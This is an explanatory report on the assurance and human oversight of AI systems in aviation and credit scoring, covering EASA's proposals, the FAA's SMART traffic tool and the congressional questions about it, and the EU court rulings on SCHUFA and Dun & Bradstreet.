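The guarantee is valid but far from the targets, because it permits one miss in twenty. It is also an average, so the network could miss more often in haze and less often in sunshine. To guarantee no more than one miss in ten million, the method would need almost ten million images. Its margin would then be the largest error in the whole set, which might make the resulting box too big to be useful.

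The design of the whole aircraft system has to close the remaining gap. The manufacturer could have the system compare the outline with the runway's position according to satellite navigation, and remove the outline if the two disagree. Suppose this check misses one wrong outline in 1,000. If the two systems fail independently, a wrong outline stays on the display in fewer than 3 approaches in 10 million, or fewer than 1.5 times per 10 million flight hours. That is close to the target for hazardous failures, but the manufacturer would have to show both that the check misses only 1 in 1,000 and that the systems fail independently. The pilot's eyes are a less independent check, because haze affects both them and the camera.

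EASA told Halldale that it is also "initially limiting the criticality level" of learned systems, which would keep them out of functions where an error could do the most harm. This is the most convincing part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on anyone proving a very small error rate.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for assurance one level less strict than normal, except where failure would be catastrophic. The idea has some appeal because existing rules give no credit for accidents that a system prevents. But a manufacturer would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had been used much in service, and a lower assurance level would mean less evidence about its failures.

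### The pilot's part, and monitoring in service

EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. At 140 knots on a three-degree descent, an aircraft at 200 feet is about 16 seconds from the ground. A pilot who first notices a wrong outline at that height has little time to work out what happened. The manufacturer therefore has to decide what the display shows when the network's confidence is low, and training has to cover when pilots should ignore the outline or abandon the landing.

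In EASA's proposals, explainability means in practice that explanations should suit the situation. A pilot on final approach needs to know if the aid is outside its domain or disagrees with the satellite position. A map of the pixels that influenced the network would distract the pilot, although it could be very useful to an accident investigator later.

Waller's slides also list the risk of de-skilling among the issues that applicants must consider. A pilot who always sees the runway outlined gets less practice at finding it unaided, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Her remedy, regular practice by hand, would mean switching the aid off for some approaches.

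Organisations would have to keep collecting evidence after a system is approved. EASA told Halldale that this would include defining performance indicators, detecting deviations and keeping records for investigators. For the runway aid, an airline could record each disagreement between the outline and the satellite position. If these became more common after an airport changed its runway lights, the manufacturer would know to check the new lights as a possible cause.

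However, the aid would not be allowed to correct itself, because EASA's current proposal rules out learning during operations in certified environments. The manufacturer would instead train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change. This slows improvement, but it means that the network in the aircraft is the same one that was tested.

### What is binding and what is still a proposal

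The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet the requirements mainly through aviation approval.

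EASA is responsible for preparing those rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divides the work into four parts: a general framework, guidance on how to comply with it, changes to the rules for the fields that Article 108 covers, and changes to the rules for other fields, such as aerodromes. The rules to be amended include those on aircraft design, pilot licensing, drones and ground handling.

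NPA 2025-07 covers the general framework and guidance. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported a three-month consultation and a second notice to follow in 2026, which would apply the framework to the rules of each field. EASA's paper for the September 2026 Asia-Pacific conference listed the first notice among its recent work but not the second. The concept paper is further from law than the notices. It sets out objectives that manufacturers can prepare for. The consultation on its proposed third issue closed on 12 August 2026.

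Manufacturers also need more detailed guidance on how to do the work. A joint committee of SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, is writing a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical products that contain AI. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. The two bodies published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation in 2021, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), so agreement on a method has taken at least five years.

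The US FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and using existing aviation safety methods and industry standards where possible. The roadmap creates no new requirements for manufacturers.

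### Objections from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should avoid rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in operations where safety is at stake, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Level 2 already allows more than this, since the system can act by itself under oversight. EASA's statements in the same article are not direct replies to the pilots, but they show that it would allow the system more authority than the ECA would, subject to stricter assurance, human oversight and limits on criticality.

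*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by ECA and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further. It proposes that AI present a pilot only with options, "never a fixed outcome", and indicate its confidence in each. This is sensible for choosing an airport after an engine failure, when the crew has time to compare. It would be dangerous in an encounter like the one at Überlingen, because two crews given options could both choose to descend. A better principle is probably to give pilots a choice whenever they have time to make one.

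The pilots' argument about responsibility is stronger. ECA and IFALPA warn that if pilots share decisions with an AI system, it may become unclear who is liable, and people may then act to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. A pilot might follow doubtful advice because it is easier to defend at an inquiry. EASA tells authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation, but this doesn't settle who is responsible.

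The organisations also consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they process their inputs. Read strictly, this would exclude the runway aid and most other neural networks. EASA's approach allows a network whose inner workings nobody can fully follow, as long as its makers can show what data it learned from, where it works and how it behaves there. That seems reasonable for an outline that the aircraft checks against its satellite position. The pilots' objection is much stronger for a system with no independent check, because the error bounds alone are too weak to replace understanding.

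EASA surveyed aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* gives an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Their concerns included privacy, liability and the limits of AI's performance, which have little to do with pilots' authority. The moderate average and the many rejections suggest that people judge each use separately, much as EASA does with its levels.

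*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) raises a more practical complaint from developers, that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about an operation into a design domain for the network. The runway aid's eight conditions were a matter of judgement, and another developer might have chosen twelve. The joint standard may help by describing how to look for relevant conditions, but it cannot guarantee that a team finds them.

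Cost is another worry, especially for smaller companies, although Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* attributes it only to unnamed experts. EASA addresses this through proportionality, under which the effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the system. An AI tool that helps an approved organisation with its work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That exemption could save a maintenance company a great deal of money, but it would put the burden of catching errors on the person who checks the output, who may become less careful after seeing the tool be right several hundred times in a row.

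## SMART: the FAA's 2026 tool for planning air traffic

While EASA was still writing its rules, the FAA began using a machine-learning system across all US airspace. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) forecasts where air traffic will become congested and recommends changes to flights' routes and departure times. It only gives advice, which FAA staff and airlines can reject. FAA officials treat this as the main reason not to worry about the system, but members of Congress have asked for evidence that SMART works.

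### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Phillip Buckendorf runs Air Space Intelligence (ASI), the Boston company that builds SMART. He said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool is for traffic managers and that controllers will still keep aircraft apart. Controllers watch the flights in their own block of airspace, called a sector, and tell pilots to turn, climb, descend or slow down so that no two aircraft come too close. Traffic managers work further ahead and try to keep the number of flights within what airports and sectors can handle. If they expect an evening storm to halve an airport's arrivals, they can hold some flights on the ground and reroute others.

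The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the announcement of ASI's contract, says that staff often need numerous screens and spreadsheets to find the information they use. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty, to forecast traffic hours, days or weeks ahead. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI.

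Suppose (with invented numbers) that a sector can handle 15 aircraft at once, and SMART forecasts 19 at four o'clock because a storm will close the sector to the north. SMART could propose sending four of them through the sector to the south, where it forecasts only ten, or delaying their takeoff by 20 minutes.

SMART is part of Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), a larger platform that ASI is building under the same contract. FMDS will replace the FAA's ageing Traffic Flow Management System and supply the data that the national command center uses to balance flights against capacity. FMDS is still in development, but FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the agency had picked out SMART as a part it could test with airlines in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

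ASI already sells similar software, Flyways AI, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. Their experience is some evidence that the forecasts are useful, but an airline's dispatchers manage their own flights, while the FAA has to consider how moving one flight affects all the others.

### How a recommendation reaches a flight

NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* describes the FAA's best example, a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. FAA specialists at a 24-hour SMART operations center near Washington study the system's output and decide what to recommend. Their recommendation goes to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which relays it to the local facilities. Local managers then decide whether to use it, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). If they agree, the airline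 receives the new route and can also decline it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). If the airline accepts, the aircraft flies the new route and controllers along the way separate it from other traffic as usual.

The local facility is probably the most useful check because its managers, like the bank clerk who rings the cardholder, may have information that SMART lacks. For example, a radio may be faulty, or a controller may have just gone home ill.

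The manager who accepts a reroute is usually not the controller who will handle the extra aircraft. The Atlanta newspaper says controllers accept reroutes, whereas Ryan says local management does. Controllers can always turn an aircraft to keep it clear of another, but that doesn't mean they can refuse the plan that sent it there.

### From contract to nationwide use

ASI, Palantir and Thales were already working on the project in May 2026. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026), in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, reported that one participant said the project did not focus on "safety critical functions". On 22 June the FAA announced the 12-year contract with ASI, worth about $875 million.

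The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. "We slow roll this," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. He thought passengers might not notice a difference by Christmas. The FAA planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days, until about 20 December.

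The rollout was faster than that. SMART reached the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, according to the Atlanta newspaper. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA extended it to all 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports.

### What the reported savings measure

The FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is 3.6 flights a day, and a total of 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons saved. If the three Washington-area airports handled 2,000 flights a day (an assumed round number), the 36 minutes saved each day would average about one second per flight. A cautious trial should start small, but 180 flights provide little evidence to support extending the tool to the whole country.

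Use was also uneven, which the daily average doesn't show. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights took SMART's reroutes around bad weather in Atlanta on 4 November. If the FAA's total includes those flights, they make up 16% of it. The 50 days fell in autumn, so they missed the summer thunderstorms and most of the winter weather that cause many of the worst delays.

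A more basic difficulty is that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the 10-minute savings or which period it used for comparison, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). If an airline plans a flight of 2 hours 40 minutes to avoid a storm and SMART finds a route that takes 2 hours 30 minutes, SMART saves 10 minutes compared with the plan. But if a controller would have offered the pilot a shortcut that saved six minutes once the storm moved, SMART saves only four. The reroute may also delay another flight, and an average over rerouted flights would leave out that delay.

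The FAA has reported no comparison group and did not say in its announcement how often facilities accepted the advice. The only acceptance figure comes from Delta, whose chief executive has publicly backed SMART. Delta says Atlanta-area FAA facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86%), but the newspaper does not make clear which dates the count covers, and no reasons are given for the eight refusals. A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice was good or that busy managers approved nearly everything.

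The FAA could run a fair test with only 180 recommendations by withholding a random half and comparing the flights' actual times. If times on a given route had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the test would measure the average saving to within about 4.5 minutes, so a real saving of 10 minutes would be easy to detect.

Safety is much harder to measure this way. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, that would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 60 reroutes cause one.

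### Three letters from Congress

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART and to answer a list of questions by 19 October (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment before the launch, and how accurate the models are in severe weather or with poor data. They also asked how much weight staff should give the recommendations, whether controllers can override one that their managers have accepted, and whether anyone records this. These questions are much more useful than asking whether a human is in charge, which the FAA had already answered many times.

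The letter also cites a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that classes AI used in traffic control systems as "high-impact". Agencies must test such AI before use, train its operators, assess its effects and have the assessment independently reviewed. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as high-impact. The answer may depend on whether a tool that advises traffic managers counts as part of a traffic control system. The FAA's statements that SMART controls nothing suggest a narrow reading that would exclude it.

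On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and FMDS. According to MeriTalk, they wanted to know whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability. They set no deadline. They also worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" describes a language model making things up better than it describes a forecasting tool's errors, but a forecasting model can also give a confident wrong answer in conditions its data did not cover, as the hypothetical fraud model did with the £24,000 car.

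The FAA did not address the questions about testing and training when it announced the nationwide expansion. Three days later, on 13 November, a telecommunications failure led the agency to stop flights across the country for more than four hours, and many people wondered whether SMART was to blame.

The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause of the ground stop, and the evidence supports that conclusion. Bedford says in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) that a technician for the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new piece of communications equipment in Arkansas on 21 October. According to Bedford, the technician tried again on 13 November without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, forced the change through, and set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. L3Harris gives a somewhat different cause, an incompatibility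 between two types of router, but neither account involves SMART.

The agency also pointed out that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). This is a good reason to think that a fault in SMART could not crash the controllers' equipment. It is a much weaker reason to think that controllers are protected from bad advice, which reaches them through people.

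Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote to Bedford on 24 November, asking for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and its plans to keep traffic moving if the system failed. They also mentioned reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. Those reports are unproven, but they matter because the FAA's safety argument depends on staff who feel free to say no. The lawmakers wanted an answer by 30 November. The FAA told reporters that it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

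No written reply appears to be public. The closest equivalent is Bedford's testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December, a day after the deadline. The answers below come from that testimony and earlier statements.

| Question | What officials have said |
|---|---|
| Why expand before the 90 days were over? | Aviation stakeholders asked to test SMART on routes outside the Washington area |
| Which benchmarks showed that it was ready? | A safety officer works within the project, and SMART is separate from controllers' systems; Bedford named no benchmarks |
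| Did the FAA test it and train staff first? | Phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the expansion |
| Who can refuse a recommendation? | Local facilities can, and controllers keep authority over separation |

Bedford also said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that assessments preceded the expansion, unless they covered something narrower. The FAA can reasonably use wider operation as part of a test, since operating the tool in Washington's airspace cannot show how it performs over Texas. But a test needs criteria for failure, and the FAA has not published any.

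### The people who were not consulted

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had played no part in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not comment on its effects on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. It later added that new technology should complement controllers' judgement, not replace it. In these statements, NATCA neither endorsed SMART nor called it unsafe. Larsen told the December hearing that key labour groups were contradicting the FAA's assurances that nothing had changed for controllers, which goes further than NATCA's own statements.

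Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said on launch day that officials had told him controllers were not consulted about the design or trained to use the system. The FAA could reasonably answer that controllers don't need training on software they never use. Leaving them out of the design is harder to defend, because they know which sectors become difficult when two streams of traffic cross and would be the first to notice if SMART's reroutes made that worse.

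Airlines have been more enthusiastic, at least in public. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said that SMART could significantly reduce delays in bad weather, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. But the October letter cites airline officials who thought the tool was not yet ready to transform operations immediately.

### Whether advice needs less proof

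Buckendorf's statement that "The machine never makes a decision" sums up the case for lighter requirements. The argument has merit because a wrong reroute from SMART usually wastes time and fuel, whereas a wrong answer from TCAS II can put two aircraft on course for each other with half a minute left. Several people see the reroute before it is flown, often well before the aircraft nears the problem. If they all miss the mistake, controllers still separate the traffic, and airliners still have TCAS. It would be wasteful to hold a planning tool to the failure rates demanded of a collision-avoidance system, and FedScoop reports that SMART's purpose is to cut delays, not to improve safety.

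But the FAA also says that SMART and FMDS will ease controllers' workload by reducing congestion before flights depart. If so, a bad forecast can add to that workload. In the earlier example, SMART sends four flights to the southern sector, which then has 14 aircraft and a capacity of 15. If the storm drifts south and cuts the capacity to ten, the controller there has four aircraft too many, and several pilots are asking to fly around the cloud. The controller still has full authority over separation but less time for each aircraft. The FAA is already thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many work compulsory overtime.

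SMART is most attractive, and riskiest, when it opens airspace that the older system would have closed. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told the Atlanta newspaper that the older system often ruled out flying where better weather information shows that flights can go. Wrongly keeping airspace closed delays passengers, but wrongly opening it means controllers have to deal with flights that meet a storm. The average number of minutes saved includes the benefit of opening more airspace, but doesn't show how often the weather turned out worse than forecast.

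Traffic managers also make bad plans, and storms can drift from any forecast, so the useful comparison is between SMART's mistakes and those of the old methods. The difference is unlikely to matter much at 3.6 reroutes a day. It could matter a great deal if the FAA relies on SMART in every region, because one wrong forecast can then affect dozens of flights at once.

The layers of review may also provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose the specialists, the command center and the local managers would each miss one bad recommendation in ten. If they judge independently, one bad recommendation in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the second and third groups simply trust the first, one in ten does. The real rate will lie somewhere between, depending partly on whether local managers use their own information or the same SMART forecast. The October letter warns of automation bias among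 overworked staff. Experiments in other settings have measured this bias in human reviewers.

Responsibility is also unclear. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, the lawmakers asked who would answer for a recommendation that contributed to an accident. If specialists, a command center, a local manager and an airline all agree to a route, each could fairly say that the others had approved it.

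An advisory tool therefore needs different evidence from a system that acts alone, and probably less, but it still needs some. Under EASA's proposals, even a system that only helps a person decide would need assurance in proportion to the harm it could do. For SMART, the FAA could compare the number of aircraft forecast for each sector with the number that arrived, especially during storms. It could have staff practise planning traffic without the tool, to prepare for outages. It could also publish how many recommendations each facility rejected and why, if facilities record their reasons.

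## Credit scoring: when a score counts as the decision

FAA officials answer doubts about SMART by saying that people make the decisions. Credit agencies have long said much the same about their scores. An agency calculates how likely someone is to repay and sends the score to a bank or telephone company, which decides whether to offer a contract. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that if the company relies heavily on the score, the agency has already made a decision by producing it.

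### How a scorecard turns facts into odds

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. The points usually come from fitting a logistic model, the kind of formula used in the three-weight fraud example, to records of past borrowers. The total represents the odds of repayment, or the number of borrowers who repay for each one who does not.

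People choose the scale. Suppose a lender decides that 600 points will mean odds of 30 to 1, and that every 20 extra points will double the odds:

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20)

A score of 620 then means 60 to 1, and 580 means 15 to 1. The reverse formula turns the model's output into points:

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30) ≈ 502 + 28.9 × ln(odds)

The weights in a logistic model are changes in ln(odds), the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying a weight by 28.9 converts it into points. If a missed payment has a weight of −1.04, it lowers the score by 30 points, which corresponds to dividing the odds by about 2.8.

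Here is one applicant's scorecard, with invented numbers and a cut-off of 600.

| Fact | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| One missed payment in the past two years | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| 85% of her card limit in use | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Three credit applications in the past year | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 580 | 630 | 602 |

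A lender refuses an applicant whose score gives her a 1 in 16 chance of defaulting. If it earns €100 on a good loan and loses €2,500 on a bad one, lending to 16 people with her score would earn €1,500 from the 15 who repay and lose €2,500 on the one who defaults. Refusing them all therefore makes commercial sense, even though most of them would have repaid.

To find the reasons, the lender looks for the facts that lost her the most points. Compared with all applicants, she lost the most for the missed payment (25 points), followed by her card use (15). Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost the most for her card use (12 points), followed by the missed payment (10), and lost none for the three applications. Under the official commentary on the American credit rules, the lender may use either comparison. The first explains why she scored below the typical applicant, and the second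 why she fell short of the cut-off.

### The same applicant and a model of many trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether an applicant uses more than 80% of her card limit and, only if she does, whether she has missed a payment. Each path ends in a small number, and a model of this kind adds up the numbers from several hundred trees. It can pick up combinations that a simple scorecard misses, but a missed payment no longer changes the score by a fixed number of points.

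Suppose such a model, on the same scale, gives a typical applicant 650 and this one 575. On their own, the three applications would lower the score by 20 points, the card use by 15 and the missed payment by 10. The combination of the card use and the missed payment lowers it by another 30. There are at least three ways to divide the 75-point difference among these factors.

| Fact | Points lost if added alone to a typical applicant | Points regained if corrected alone for this applicant | Average over every order of adding the facts |
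|---|---|---|---|
| Three applications | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 85% of card limit in use | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| One missed payment | 10 | 40 | 25 |

The last column gives the Shapley values, which split the shared 30 points equally. They add up to the 75 points she lost, whereas the middle column adds up to 105 because it counts the shared points twice.

By the first method, the three applications are the main reason, but without them she would score 595 and the lender would still refuse her. Correcting the card use alone would bring her to 620, and correcting the missed payment alone would bring her to 615. So the middle column is the most useful for someone who wants to know what would have got her the loan, even though its figures don't add up neatly. All three columns describe the model correctly, but they don't show whether the model is right about her or whether she actually missed the payment.

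### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). Companies check people's credit even for a current account or a mobile phone contract.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner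 to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Court had never interpreted before, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

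SCHUFA's activity was plainly automated, so two conditions remained. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found the effect significant because the Wiesbaden court had established that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

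The Court also made a practical argument, which is probably the most persuasive part of the judgment. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so she could be left without an explanation from either company.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as the decision depends on how strongly it influences the outcome, not on who formally signs the refusal. Having a bank clerk confirm every low score does not by itself exempt the agency from Article 22. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers clearly meets the test, while one that also considers their income and savings and refuses 70 might not. Applicants can't easily find out how heavily a bank relies on the score.

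Scoring that falls under Article 22 is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but it had serious doubts about that section, which regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Court left that question to the German judges.

### What the applicant must be able to understand

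In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

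According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the company supplied included a score showing that CK had very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers to check whether the explanation was true.

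The Court confirmed a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people could not follow either. The explanation must be concise and let the person understand which of her data the agency used and how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The middle column of the table gives this information for the invented applicant above, who would have passed with lower card use but not with fewer applications.

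This standard is sensible for someone who wants to contest a refusal, but it protects less well against a false explanation. CK could not have found the contradiction in her case by reading a clear account of the wrong calculation. The Court addressed that problem indirectly, by requiring an agency that claims trade secrecy to hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first. Checking the explanation against the real calculation therefore depends on an authority or judge with the time and expertise to do it. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg.

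### Germany's new rules and SCHUFA's new score

Germany has replaced the doubtful section 31 with a new section 37a. The Bundestag passed it on 17 April 2026, according to the federal government's reply to questions from members of parliament, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), contains the text and the reasons for it, and sets 20 November 2026 as the starting date.

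Section 37a permits automated scoring under conditions. Scores may not use age, sex, names, social network data, addresses, bank account payments, or sensitive data such as health information. The old law allowed addresses as long as they weren't the only data used, and the committee thought this did too little to prevent discrimination. On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weighting of those that influenced the score most, who received it, and how much it can predict.

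The committee suggests stating a Gini coefficient to show a score's predictive power. If the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted 80% of the time, the Gini coefficient is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Random ranking would give 0. The coefficient helps in comparing scoring systems, but an applicant can't tell from it whether her own score is misleading.

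She can also contest the decision, state her view and have a person decide. The committee's cost estimate for this assumes that 5% of eight million enquiries a year bring a less than positive result, and that 5% of the people affected object. That makes 20,000 objections, which at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time employees for the whole country. The committee admits that the number of objections is a very rough guess. The 15 minutes include fetching the data and writing the reply. A reviewer could spot an obvious mix-up in that time, but would need much longer to find out whether a telephone company wrongly reported a missed payment.

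It also matters which company the applicant writes to, because each is responsible only for its own decision. If the missed payment was recorded in error, the agency can delete it, which raises her scorecard total from 580 to 610. The bank's reviewer can lend to her anyway but can't correct the agency's record. Nobody seems to know how common such errors are. The German federal government said it had no information on the extent of wrong or unlawful entries and referred the question to the states' data protection authorities.

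The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to parts of the reform, arguing that the SCHUFA ruling concerned only scores from outside agencies and that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention. The committee's reasons partly address the second point by exempting fraud checks such as automatic address matching in online shops. The credit agency CRIF said in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) that parts of an earlier draft violated EU law. This objection has some basis, because the Court said in the SCHUFA case that member states may not add their own conditions to some of the GDPR's grounds for processing data. The AfD, an opposition party, predicted that applicants would consent to the use of banned data to get better terms.

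SCHUFA changed its scoring method on 17 March 2026, before the law took effect. In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas calls this one of the most significant changes to German consumer scoring in recent years. The new scorecard gives points for twelve criteria (Biallo, 2026), and consumers can calculate their scores themselves, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*.

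A consumer who does so may still not know the score her bank uses. SCHUFA says on its website that about 25% of the companies that bought its older industry scores have switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first, which is reasonable for a change that affects so many loans. Until a lender switches, it can refuse someone on an old score while she sees a good new one, much as happened to CK in Austria.

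### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a scorecard with hand-chosen points might not be covered. The GDPR rulings apply to both AI scoring systems and such scorecards.

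The stop button is the least important of the Article 14 oversight powers for credit scoring. A refusal takes effect immediately, but a lender can reverse it the next day, so the power to reverse a decision matters more. A separate duty requires lenders to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

Like the clerk who checks a card purchase, the reviewer also needs information that the model lacks, and may have to phone the applicant about the missed payment to get it. A lender that measures its staff by cases closed per hour would discourage that call while still complying with the wording of Article 14. Experiments, including some on lending decisions, have tested how well reviewers catch a model's mistakes.

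The Act also covers cases that can fall outside Article 22. It provides for an explanation when a lender bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person took part in the decision.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in 2026 postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so applicants keep the rights that OQ and CK asserted, but they will wait longer for the requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and technical documentation. These provide more evidence of a score's reliability than an explanation of one refusal can, although banks already validate their models internally.

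### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether or not a score counts as the decision. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This rule applies whether a person or a program refused the application, and the lender cannot cite failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason.

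If the lender used a credit agency's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency and disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Under this rule, OQ would have received at least part of the information she wanted without asking.

However, the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four is unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore give "proportion of card limit in use" as a reason without stating that 85% was too high or what level would have been acceptable. American applicants routinely receive reasons, though in less detail than the Luxembourg court described.

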